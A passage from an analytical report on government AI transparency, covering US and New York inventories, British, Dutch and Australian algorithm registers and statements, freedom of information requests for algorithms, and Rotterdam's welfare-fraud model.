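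The agency accepted GAO's recommendation to write proper procedures. Later that month, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require the agency to report to Congress on its AI every year, FedScoop reported. A second bill, the U.S. Congress' *Small Business Administration Artificial Intelligence Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* (2026), would require the agency to carry out GAO's recommendations.

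### Blank fields and a deadline

Inventories published on time can still be incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. These records matter most to the public because they include medical and law enforcement systems.

OMB had given agencies until April 3, 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Several had just posted revised inventories. The Department of Labor added risk categories and said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. Veterans Affairs filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA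 said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the monitoring plan was unfinished and no independent review had taken place.

The figures for Veterans Affairs are hard to reconcile with the Brookings finding. If all 90 records were complete, and complete records made up less than 15 percent of the total, there would be more than 600 deployed high-impact uses, but the entire inventory has only 445 high-impact uses, deployed or not. Either Brookings used data from before the update, or many of the new entries describe a safeguard as "in process", which Brookings counted as missing.

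An agency could also meet the deadline by reclassifying a system as not high-impact, because it then no longer had to show that the safeguards existed. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The original labels may well have been mistakes.

There is little evidence that press questions prompted these corrections. The deadline is enough to explain them, and none of the agencies FedScoop quoted credited the press. The Department of Labor and the Environmental Protection Agency posted their updates within days of the article, so a reporter's email might have sped them up. But the departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update when the article appeared, despite being asked the same questions.

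### New York City's list

Local Law 35 requires New York City agencies to report tools that analyse data with AI, predictive analytics or a similar method and that make or help make decisions materially affecting the public's rights, benefits, safety or other interests. According to the NYC Municipal Library, each record must include the tool's purpose, the type of data, how the agency uses the results, any vendor involved and, if known, the month when use began.

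The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) covers 2025. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 reported a total of 86 tools and 39 reported none. The report names those 39 agencies, and the city also publishes the records as a dataset, so outsiders can access them in bulk.

Alex Foard of the city's technology office told a City Council hearing in October 2024 that compliance had been 100 percent in all four years, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024). This seems to mean that every agency had filed. In citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked how his office knew that the filings were accurate, and Foard replied that agencies certify their own compliance and that "we accept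 that certification".

Gutiérrez had in mind the Department of Buildings, which had reported zero tools even though a 2023 audit by the State Comptroller had described a tool connected with the department that identifies defects in façades. Foard said the decision was up to the department, but he agreed to go back to the department about it. Its entry for 2025 is still zero. The tool may have fallen out of use, or it may fail one of the three tests, but the city doesn't publish reasons for a zero. Before 2023, the city's reports gave both the number of tools that agencies had identified and the number they reported, so readers could see how many the agencies had left out.

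The Comptroller's follow-up audit in August 2026 found that the city had only partly implemented each of the three recommendations from 2023, Smart Cities Dive reports. The city still had no complete inventory of its AI, and City & State describes the reliance on agencies to report their own tools as a recurring concern in the audit. The technology office replied that its latest report contained a record number of tools, but that doesn't show the list is complete. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which the council wanted in place by June 2026, is supposed to assess the tools and take complaints from the public. By August it had six budgeted positions, but City Hall had announced nothing about its work.

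### What readers could and couldn't conclude

Most known readers of these inventories are intermediaries: reporters, auditors, legislators and policy researchers. Government Executive used the federal inventory to count 102 uses of Copilot and 25 mentions of Anthropic's Claude, which the Trump administration has since ordered agencies to stop using. Brookings found that five agencies accounted for just over half of all reported uses, and that nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were still pilots or not yet in operation.

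Members of the public have also influenced one list. New York's technology office held four sessions in Queens libraries in summer 2025, with 10 to 30 people at each. It then asked agencies for more detail about data and vendors, and added questions about how often each tool runs and how autonomous it is.

Brookings also used the federal data to show that agencies apply the same rule differently. One Justice Department office classed PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, as high-impact, while another office listed what appears to be the same tool as not high-impact. Immigration and Customs Enforcement classed systems as not high-impact if their output wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, still classed systems as high-impact when their output wasn't the sole basis. Finding these contradictions requires comparing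 many records, which is much easier with a consolidated file.

It is far harder to tell from the inventories how fast governments are adopting AI. Even the size of the federal increase from 2024 to 2025 is uncertain. Government Executive reports a rise of 105 percent and Brookings a rise of 69 percent, although they agree on the 2025 total. Government Executive started from 1,757 uses in 2024, while the Brookings percentages imply about 2,130. GAO's figure for 2022 is 1,200 uses, but Brookings counts only 710 for 2023. That gap more likely reflects a difference in what they counted than a fall in federal use of AI.

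Changes in the reporting rules also distort the trend. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 in a year after the agency started to include research and development projects. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use hadn't changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the overall increase would be about 50 percent instead of 69. Some agencies also list statistical programming languages such as R as AI, occasionally several times, while others don't list them.

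The count of risky systems has a similar problem, because the definition changed. In 2024 agencies had to flag uses that "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes, and they flagged 351. In 2025 the test narrowed to "principal basis", and they flagged 445. To separate new systems from new labels, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. It found 32 that had lost their risk label, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department, and eight that had gained one. Several agencies don't give their uses permanent identification numbers, so Brookings couldn't match a use that had been renamed, and it would appear as one use that ended and another that began.

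New York's list makes it easier to tell which additions were new that year and which were older tools that an agency hadn't reported before, because it records when an agency first used each tool. The total rose from 55 tools to 86 in 2025. Only two of the 86 came from agencies that were reporting for the first time.

None of these methods can reveal a system that an agency left out. COMPAS was already well known when California's corrections department answered "none". State auditors described the façade tool in their review of city agencies, and GAO identified the loan-fraud model while auditing the Small Business Administration. People can also find unlisted systems through records requests.

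## Algorithm registers in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia

Britain asks government departments for a detailed record of each algorithmic tool, whereas the American inventories are long lists with short entries. The Netherlands runs a national register that more than 500 public organisations have joined. Australia asks each agency for a single statement about its use of AI in general. None of the three schemes includes a penalty for publishing nothing.

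### The British recording standard

The British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public concern had grown after students protested in 2020 against an algorithm that calculated their A-level grades, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a study for the Global Partnership on AI.

Each record has two tiers. Tier 1 is written for the general public and describes in a few sentences what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. Tier 2 covers the tool's owner and supplier, its technical design, the data and the risks. The government's guidance for public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), describes the expected readers of tier 2 as mainly civil society organisations, journalists and other public bodies. GPAI counted 72 variables in the British repository, compared with 19 in one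 run by a Chilean university.

Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. Legal, communications and senior staff may then have to approve it, which would give a department several chances to remove anything awkward. A member of the British team told GPAI that they expected the sign-off to be like the sign-off for a press release.

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out which tools need a record. A tool is in scope if it has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect, or if it interacts directly with the public. Influence is significant if the tool "meaningfully assists" the decision, so software that only sorts cases for an official can qualify. An employer in New York can avoid an audit by giving a score less weight, but that would be harder to justify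 under the British test. Scope depends more on how a tool is used than on its technology. A program that reads handwriting needs a record if it processes application forms for a public service, but not if it digitises an archive. Models that inform general policy are normally out of scope, and so is a civil servant's occasional use of Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a meeting.

The duty applies to central government departments and to arm's-length bodies, such as the Land Registry, that serve or regularly deal with the public. Councils can publish records voluntarily.

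A department decides what to withhold by treating the full record as if someone had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. It publishes what it would have to release and removes the rest or describes it in vaguer terms. The policy recommends marking a withheld field as exempt and giving the reason. If the department would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes no record. According to the policy, this is expected to be rare, but outsiders can't check, so secrecy is another possible reason for null compliance.

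### From six records to 125

Few organisations used the standard while it was voluntary. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that there were 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, so about six came from the first two and a half years.

The government made the standard mandatory for departments in February 2024 but didn't publish the policy on scope and exemptions until December. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to adopt the standard, told the Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments and civil society groups, that teams may agree in a meeting but not submit their records immediately. The partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* attributes the slow start to the work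 of finding the tools and persuading staff that recording them was part of their job.

The total passed 70 during 2025 and reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The article also reports that departments met their main target of publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified by March of that year.

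The target excluded the arm's-length bodies and any tool that a department identified after March 2025, so a department could meet it despite having overlooked one of its own tools. The Government Digital Service describes the result as "a full picture" of algorithms in central government services, but its roadmap doesn't give the number of tools identified. Some of the 125 records also come from councils and devolved governments that had no duty to publish, so the share of identified tools that departments published can't be calculated from these figures.

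The records describe tools of very different importance. One tool helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit, and another automatically pays energy rebates to vulnerable households. The Met Office has published a record for the supercomputer that forecasts the weather.

The repository offered no file with all the records when GPAI studied it in 2024, so a researcher who wanted to compare records had to collect them page by page. The central team updated a record by hand if the department reported a change. The scope policy asks departments to mark a tool as retired when they stop using it, which keeps its record available.

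### A Dutch register without a legal duty

The Dutch register is more than ten times as large. It opened with 109 entries in December 2022 and had 291 by mid-February 2024, according to *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes*, an article on the Dutch local government news site Gemeente.nu. On June 5, 2026, Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 entries and 513 affiliated organisations. Since July 2025, entries had risen by 40 percent and organisations by only 9 percent, so most new entries probably came from organisations that had already joined.

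No law obliges Dutch public bodies to publish. In 2024 visitors to the Algorithm Register could still read that a legal obligation would come. In September 2025 Eddie van Marum, the junior interior minister, told parliament in a letter that it was not the right time for one (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). He relied instead on audits and on ministries' promises to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. Ministries report their progress every year, and Van Marum asked the central government's audit service to test whether the entries were accurate and complete.

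The Dutch finance ministry told the Tweede Kamer in 2025 that the tax authority had 84 algorithms in the register's category for impactful systems. The authority had dealt with only 39 of them, in 35 entries because it combined some. These figures are unusually informative because they include the agency's own count of what it should publish.

The dashboard shows which municipalities have joined and which have published. Amsterdam has 69 entries and Utrecht 45. Maastricht has joined but published nothing, and Amstelveen hasn't joined. A reader can't tell whether Maastricht has no relevant algorithms or hasn't yet described them. Since January 2024, organisations have been able to explain on their own page why they don't publish, according to Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024). This could serve as a negative declaration, but it is optional.

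The Dutch register is also easier to study than the British one. Anyone can download all the entries as a spreadsheet, in Dutch or English, and a web archive saves the site daily. The early entries were poor. In a 2023 thesis, Janssen found that organisations had correctly completed an average of only 15 percent of the fields that call for a particular type of data. The register adopted a final publication standard later that year and began showing editors an error message if they left required fields empty, so the figure may well be out of date.

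### What 27 interviews can show

The most direct evidence on whether anyone benefits from the Dutch registers comes from *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025). Esther Nieuwenhuizen, then a doctoral researcher at Utrecht University, interviewed 27 people and analysed 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public organisations that build registers. Others came from oversight authorities and societal watchdogs, the two groups she considered key users.

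She found that public organisations disclose selectively and that neither group of users found the registers useful. She also found signs that registers could make organisations use algorithms more responsibly, including a "potential disciplining effect". She concluded that the registers were "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the organisations that fill them in, but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency.

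Organisations can be selective at several points. In slides from an earlier stage of the research, Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) divide the work of disclosure into steps and list "gaming the system" under the review step, when staff rewrite internal documentation for outside readers. Some omissions are justified. The Dutch competition and consumer regulator told NL Digital Government that it describes some algorithms only in broad terms because companies could otherwise undermine its supervision. Readers can't easily tell whether a description is vague for a reason like this or because vagueness suits the organisation.

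The interviews are good evidence of what watchdogs thought of the registers, but those views may be out of date. When the study appeared in January 2025, the national register had 675 entries, less than half as many as in June 2026. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), which coordinates the supervision of algorithms, has urged the new government to invest in the register, so it evidently sees some value in it.

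Interviews are weaker evidence for a disciplining effect. Officials who compiled a register have a reason to say the work improved their organisation, and even a candid official can't know what would have happened without it. Van Marum's letter attributes Dutch agencies' growing maturity partly to attention to the register, but also to a new government framework for algorithms, a human rights impact assessment and the EU's AI Act. An interviewee would struggle to separate these influences. Interviews with 27 people, only some of whom worked for disclosing organisations, also can't show how common the effect is.

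Interviews can show that a register can change conduct, and how it might do so. For example, an official might recall that while answering the form's question about who monitored a tool, the team found that nobody did and then appointed someone. One credible account like this would be enough, especially if dated documents supported it.

Other accounts describe the effect more confidently than Nieuwenhuizen, who used the word "potential". *The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper about Rotterdam's city register, cites her study for the claim that registers can motivate organisations to take stock of their systems and add safeguards. *Algorithmic transparency in government*, Utrecht University's summary of her doctoral thesis, goes further, saying that organisations often improve their algorithmic processes because they have to be open about them. The thesis includes three other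 studies, so it may have more support for this than the interviews alone.

A stronger test is possible because Dutch municipalities joined the register at different times. Researchers could record when each one changed or withdrew a system and check whether these changes cluster in the months before publication. They would have to compare municipalities of similar size. The data protection authority notes that smaller organisations often lag because they have less capacity to manage new technology, so the early joiners may have been the better-run ones.

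### Australia's transparency statements

Since February 2025, Australia has required most federal departments and agencies to publish an AI transparency statement on their websites. The statements are meant to make it easy for the public to understand how agencies use AI, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements*. Each statement must explain why the agency uses AI, classify the uses by type and field, and describe how they are monitored, but it doesn't have to name any systems. The policy exempts defence and intelligence, and encourages but doesn't require compliance by public bodies that are legally separate from the government.

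Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, tested the rule six months after the deadline. They found no public list of the agencies that had to comply and no central collection of statements, although agencies had to send the Digital Transformation Agency a link to each one. The team first used a program to run repeated Google searches of government websites, as a technically skilled citizen might, then went through the sites of individual bodies using a list from the federal information commissioner's office. Very few of the statements had a link in the site's main menu, where the standard recommends putting one.

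After the researchers published their first results in October 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency gave them its own list of 92 bodies. As the researchers understood it, the agency considered all 92 compliant. The list included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which had ceased operations in 2014. The researchers could find no website or statement for it.

Their final dataset has 110 statements, some voluntary, from a list of 208 bodies. They couldn't find statements for about 100 bodies. After removing those that were clearly exempt or might be covered by another body's statement, they were left with 30 that the policy might bind, including the Reserve Bank and the National Disability Insurance Agency. If the policy did bind all 30, and the agency's figure of 92 was right, the compliance rate would be about 75 percent.

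A second team, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), got a lower figure in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*. They searched for statements from 173 bodies in November 2025 and found 101, or 58 percent. Their list of bodies is nearly twice as long as the official one and probably includes some that the policy doesn't bind. The two teams found similar numbers of statements. The official figure of 100 percent and the other figures of 75 and 58 percent differ mainly because of disagreement about which bodies had to publish.

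Some statements were informative. IP Australia, which registers trade marks, described a fully automated checking tool that the public uses, and the Australian Research Council gave the name, phone number and email address of the official accountable for AI. Fourteen of the 110 bodies stated that they used no AI. Weatherall and colleagues couldn't tell from another five statements whether the agency used AI. The online safety regulator wrote only that it "may employ AI" in various functions.

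The standard caused part of the problem. It calls for agencies to disclose uses where the public may "directly interact with, or be significantly impacted by" AI without human review. Nineteen statements repeated or paraphrased this wording to say there were no such uses. A reader of the Treasury's statement, one of the nineteen, can't tell whether the Treasury has a chatbot that staff supervise, uses AI with only minor effects on people, or uses AI with major effects and has a person check the results. Weatherall and colleagues recommend asking about interaction, impact and human review separately. Fourteen statements didn't address human oversight, and seven of those came from agencies that were using AI.

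Pan and colleagues also measured how readable the statements were. The median length was 498 words, about a ninth of the median for a sample of mobile app privacy policies, but the text was just as difficult, at a college reading level. None of the statements passed a test for simple words run with the language model GPT-5. The test was harsh, since the model flagged words such as "assess" and "prepare", and only 6 percent of other government documents passed.

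The definition of AI matters more than the vocabulary. Only 41 percent of the statements defined AI, and agencies commonly left out systems that follow fixed rules. The tax office, for example, wrote that it doesn't consider rules-based analytics to be AI. *Designing transparency for government AI* cites Robodebt, Australia's best-known algorithmic failure, for generating false debts. Robodebt calculated those debts by averaging people's annual income, which is a fixed rule, so an agency could run a similar scheme today and leave it out of its AI statement. From December 10, 2026, a separate change to privacy law will close part of this gap by requiring many agencies to describe automated decision-making in their privacy policies.

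A revised AI policy took effect in December 2025. It requires agencies to keep a register of certain AI uses and assess their impact, but they don't have to publish either the register or the assessments. Weatherall and colleagues found that specific examples were the most useful part of agencies' statements, so they want agencies to include the registered uses in them.

### Trust and readers

All three governments hope that openness will increase public trust. Before it designed its standard, the British government commissioned research on this from the firm BritainThinks. In the resulting report, *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, members of the public wanted as much information as possible to be available in one place, but expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. BritainThinks called algorithmic transparency "a very low engagement topic" and thought that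 publishing information could slightly increase understanding and trust.

The records have existed for years, but there is no published evidence that they had this effect. The Government Digital Service lists an evaluation of their impact on public trust among the work it completed in March 2026. According to its roadmap, staff analysed published records to determine how well they increase understanding and trust, but the roadmap gives no sample, measures or results. The service doesn't appear to have published a report. Analysing records could show whether they are complete and readable, but to learn whether they change trust in government, the service would have to ask people, preferably comparing some who had read a record with some who hadn't. Even then, more trust wouldn't always be a good result, because an accurate record of a badly tested tool should make readers trust it less.

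Nieuwenhuizen's thesis, which included survey experiments, offers some evidence that transparency can increase trust. According to Utrecht University, she found that it can do so by telling people why an algorithm produced a certain outcome. But a register entry describes how a system works in general, not why it flagged a particular applicant's claim.

It is also unclear how many people have opened one of these registers, because none of the three governments seems to publish visitor figures. There also seem to be no surveys of how many people know the registers or statements exist. Gavin Freeguard of the campaign group Connected by Data told the Open Government Partnership that civil society groups can use the British records and explain them to the public even if few people read them directly. He also said the records were not enough to earn trust.

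Officials also argue that public bodies themselves read the registers. The British guidance includes other public organisations among the expected readers of tier 2, and the Government Digital Service says openness helps to share innovation across the public sector. Van Marum's letter still describes the Dutch register as primarily for citizens, but reports a growing role for governments, supervisors and researchers. In the Dutch software, suppliers provide template descriptions of products that many municipalities buy, so officials can fill in entries faster and anyone considering a product can look up who else has it.

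The argument is plausible, because an official buying software has a practical reason to consult a register, which most citizens never have. But the officials who make this argument offer no usage figures. Buyers are also likely to ask whether a tool works and what it costs, but may not ask whether it treats people fairly. Supervisors, which are also public bodies, do ask about fairness, but those in Nieuwenhuizen's study didn't find the registers useful.

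## Freedom of information requests for algorithms

A record released under a freedom of information law already has a reader, the person who asked for it, while an entry in a register may not. But requesters first have to find out that a system exists, work out which office holds its records, and describe them well enough for an official to find them. Requesters can learn what to ask for from an official inventory, but the agency may still refuse.

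### How a request works

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), passed in 1966, lets anyone request records from federal agencies without giving a reason. Every state has a similar law for its own public bodies. Federal agencies have 20 business days to respond, and state limits vary from a few days to about a month, but Massoglia (2026) reports in *People are requesting more government records than ever* that a request can take hundreds of days or even years. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue. Several states also have independent commissions that hear complaints.

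Freedom of information laws cover records that already exist. A requester can get a study that tested a fraud model if the agency has one, but can't make the agency carry out a study or write an explanation. What counts as a record varies. Some American officials have refused to treat software as one, while an Italian court ordered the education ministry to give a teachers' union the source code of the program that assigned teachers to schools. Britain's freedom of information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells public bodies in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that the law covers text their staff generate with AI for work, and the prompts, as long as they still hold them.

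Two of the nine exemptions in federal law come up most often with algorithms. One protects certain law enforcement records, such as those whose release could help people evade the police. The other, Exemption 4, protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court broadly expanded Exemption 4 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* in 2019 (Media Law Resource Center, 2023). Many federal courts had required agencies to show that release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. After the ruling, it was enough that the company kept the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Most software vendors could meet that test. The ruling doesn't bind the states, which have their own exemptions.

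Freedom of information laws also don't directly reach the private companies that supply governments with AI, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* points out. The public can request only the records a company has given the government, and the company may be able to influence whether those are released. One researcher asked New York's financial regulator for data about the Apple Card, a credit card that customers had accused of giving women lower limits. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reproduces the regulator's reply, addressed to the lawyer for Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. Goldman had asked the regulator to exempt its records from disclosure, and the regulator agreed.

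People who request documents can recognize noncompliance more easily than people who search for published ones. An agency that never answers a request has broken freedom of information law, whereas an employer in New York City with no posted audit may be outside the scope of the city's audit law.

### What requesters received

In autumn 2015, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Sandy Banisky of the University of Maryland had students send requests to all 50 states for documents, formulas, data, validation studies, contracts and source code for algorithms used in criminal justice, such as those informing parole, bail and sentencing. Diakopoulos (2016) reports few successes in *We need to know the algorithms the government uses*. Oregon disclosed the 16 variables and their weights in a model that predicts reoffending. North Dakota sent a spreadsheet with the equation for the date a prisoner becomes eligible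 for parole. Idaho and New Mexico sent partial descriptions of their risk assessments.

Nine states refused to give details, saying that a company owned the information. Hawaii and Maine, for example, cited the copyright on a commercial questionnaire called the LSI-R. Kentucky cited its contract with a philanthropic foundation, and Louisiana cited a contract that barred release for six months. Colorado replied that the algorithms were in software, which it didn't consider a "document". None of the states sent anything explaining how its risk assessments had been developed or evaluated.

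The students had only one semester, so some requests might have succeeded with more time or an appeal. They also had trouble making themselves understood, and Diakopoulos thinks they should have asked for "risk assessment tools", the term state officials use, instead of "criminal justice algorithms". His article doesn't give the outcome for every state, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it.

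Two law professors, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, ran a more focused test, which they published in 2018 as *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*. They chose six widely used predictive programs and sent 42 requests to state and local governments in 23 states. They wanted to know whether citizens could discover what policy judgments were built into the programs and assess how useful and fair the programs were, and found that in almost every case citizens could not.

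In another 2018 study, Katherine Fink, a journalism researcher at Pace University, reviewed the laws, court rulings and official opinions on releasing algorithms, then analysed how American agencies had responded to requests. She found both the policies and the practice inconsistent. Oregon and Colorado illustrate this, since one released the weights of its model and the other wouldn't accept that software was covered at all.

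More recent work has concentrated on the law. Sanders and Stewart (2023), in *Let's Not Be Dumb*, judged most state laws inadequate for "smart city" technology and wanted legislators to extend the definition of a public record to audio, video and large datasets. A broader definition may not be enough. Sanders, Stewart and Molchanov (2024), in *Is it Just Dumb Luck?*, reviewed the statutes and cases on access to records about licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and similar equipment. They found that officials regularly refuse access by citing law enforcement or privacy, even in states that define public records broadly. They didn't file new requests, so their review can't show how often requesters get the records anyway.

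### Refusals and missing records

Brauneis and Goodman found that agencies claimed trade secrecy too broadly, but the two professors didn't think trade secrets were the biggest obstacle. They filed their requests through MuckRock, a website that helps people do this. Many of the governments replied that they had no relevant records, according to MuckRock's *How to FOIA secret algorithms and White House summits*. If those replies were accurate, the agencies had never documented how they chose or used the programs.

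Reforms that limit trade secret claims can release only the records that agencies have. Suppose a researcher asks 100 agencies for the study that tested their software. Thirty have the study and withhold it as a trade secret, and 70 never received one. If a court rejected every trade secret claim, the researcher would get 30 studies, and the other 70 agencies would still have nothing to release.

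When an agency responds that it has no records, the requester often can't tell why. The agency may never have created the record, the vendor may have kept it, or the official may have searched in the wrong place or misunderstood the request.

Brauneis and Goodman propose that governments record what an algorithm is for and how they implemented and validated it, that contractors tell the agency enough about how they developed it, and that agencies and courts treat trade secrecy as a limited exception. The two also list eight types of information that the records should contain, and argue that the public will not usually need the source code.

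Their second condition would not have helped the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American nonprofit. EPIC spent years requesting records about fraud-detection software made by a company called Pondera. (Thomson Reuters, whose fraud software California's employment department uses, bought Pondera in 2020.) Many agencies never replied. Others released contracts that required Pondera to deliver validation tests, but when EPIC asked for the results, the agencies stalled or called them proprietary, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023). Here the obstacle does seem to have been secrecy, because the contracts required the documents that EPIC wanted. EPIC hadn't even asked for the code or the training data, and it still doesn't know all the variables that the software uses.

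Lawsuits can reveal more than freedom of information requests. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, MiDAS, had an error rate of 93 percent and wrongly denied benefits to tens of thousands of people. The claimants' lawyers learned most of what they know about it by suing over seized tax refunds. But ten years after the system's launch, one of them told Feathers that he still wasn't sure he had seen the actual algorithm.

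### More requests and fewer staff

Federal agencies received about 1.5 million FOIA requests in 2024, nearly twice as many as five years earlier, while the number of FOIA officers barely changed, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026). The federal FOIA ombudsman, the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), compared fiscal years 2024 and 2025 at 25 agencies, including all 15 cabinet departments. Its *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that full-time FOIA staff fell by 16 percent, from 5,085 to 4,272, while the backlog rose by 27 percent, from 255,890 requests to 324,543. The number of overdue requests per full-time employee rose from about 50 to 76.

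The Department of Homeland Security has just over half of the backlog. The backlog at the other 24 agencies rose by 36 percent, which is probably a better guide to what someone asking one of them about an algorithm would face. The Department of Education lost 54 percent of its FOIA staff, and its backlog rose by 84 percent. The Small Business Administration increased its FOIA staff by half, and its backlog fell by 73 percent. But the Treasury lost 39 percent of its FOIA staff and its backlog hardly changed, so staffing doesn't fully explain the differences.

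Some FOIA offices have almost stopped working. The *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) describes a survey of 193 current and recent federal FOIA staff, conducted early that year by a subcommittee of the FOIA Advisory Committee, which advises the government on the law. One respondent said their agency hadn't received a request since February 2025 because it had laid off the team that took them in. Another said theirs was telling requesters to expect a 12-month wait. The respondents were anonymous volunteers, but these accounts fit the ombudsman's figures.

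Agencies released everything the requester wanted in only 12.1 percent of the requests they processed in fiscal 2024, according to Massoglia. That figure can make agencies seem less forthcoming than they are, because it includes requests closed on a technicality or because the agency found no records, and a partial release may still contain what the requester needed. Other measures can make agencies seem more forthcoming than they are. *Shadows of Transparency* (2026) argues that the usual measures of compliance reveal little about how agencies search for records and how heavily they redact them. Feathers, for example, once received a spreadsheet with every cell blacked out. An agency can send a document like that on time and cite a valid exemption.

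### Who files the requests

Most freedom of information requests have nothing to do with algorithms or with holding the government to account. Homeland Security receives more than half of all federal requests in most years, many of them from immigrants and their lawyers who need a copy of the government's file on the immigrant. In one case, the file showed that officials had ended a man's protected status by mistake, but his lawyers received it after the government had deported him to El Salvador.

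Businesses also file many requests. At some regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration, they have filed most of them, often to learn about competitors or to resell the records. The law allows this and has a separate fee category for businesses. But a researcher who wants to know how a benefits agency tests its software has to wait in the same kind of queue. Agencies could shorten these queues by giving people their own files through a simpler route and by publishing the records that companies request repeatedly. Federal law already requires agencies to post frequently requested records, but Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation told CJR that this doesn't happen often.

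Some organisations now file requests in bulk. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, filed thousands in 2024, sometimes several a minute. Metric Media, a network of more than a thousand local news sites, has also filed thousands. CJR describes these requests as automated, but they may not have involved AI, since a simple program can send requests from a template.

The number of requests written by AI is harder to estimate. In the FOIA Advisory Committee's survey, 46 percent of the staff said they had received AI-generated requests, 4 percent said they hadn't, and 50 percent didn't know. Of those who said they had, 58 percent estimated that AI wrote a tenth of their requests or less. Most judged by clues such as odd or very formal language, repeated errors, or requests that arrived seconds apart, so they would probably miss a well-written AI request. The timing is also evidence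 of automation rather than of AI, and the committee notes that letter generators and scripts could do similar things long before AI.

The British evidence is similar. Officials have told the ICO that people are using AI to write requests, and the ICO thinks this may explain why many public authorities received more of them in 2025, though it gives no figures. The officials describe long, repetitive and overly broad requests, and the ICO warns that AI may cite legal decisions that don't exist. Such a request can still be valid. An authority may ask the requester to clarify it, and may refuse it if it would cost too much to answer or is vexatious, for example if it is meant only to disrupt the authority's work.

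Many of the American staff wanted to go further and ban AI-written requests or require proof that the requester is human. A ban would be hard to enforce because half of the staff can't say whether they have received an AI-written request. It could also shut out people who use AI to work out what to ask for, which was one of the main difficulties for the Maryland students. Limits on volume would address bulk filing more directly, though they might also restrict researchers who send the same request to 50 agencies.

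### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

One investigation obtained almost everything needed to test a government algorithm. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients on their risk of fraud. The consultancy Accenture built the model, and its training data came from 12,707 earlier investigations, according to PS News (2023). Officials used the scores when choosing whom to investigate. Documents in Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* show that thousands of people with high scores were investigated and hundreds lost their benefits.

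Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, wanted the code, the model file and the training data. The code shows which facts about a person go into the model and how the program prepares them. With the model file, an outsider can calculate scores, for example by inventing a welfare recipient, changing only her gender or her Dutch language skills, and seeing how much the score changes. The training data contains the examples the model learned from and shows which combinations of characteristics occur among real people, so the tests don't have to rely on unlikely cases.

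Rotterdam first gave the journalists some of the code and technical information but no training data, which allowed only a partial audit. The journalists got the model file after a year of negotiation. The city never agreed to release the training data, but officials had unknowingly included it in the source code of some histograms they sent the journalists.

Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED used all three to rebuild and test the system. They found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender, and that basic flaws made it inaccurate as well as unfair, according to a version of their article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. For example, a poor command of Dutch could raise a person's score, and language skill can be a proxy for ethnicity.

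The Rotterdam case complicates Brauneis and Goodman's view that the public can usually do without the code. Good documents would often be enough, but the city had none on bias. It told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. A request for test results would therefore have produced nothing, and outsiders had to do the test themselves.

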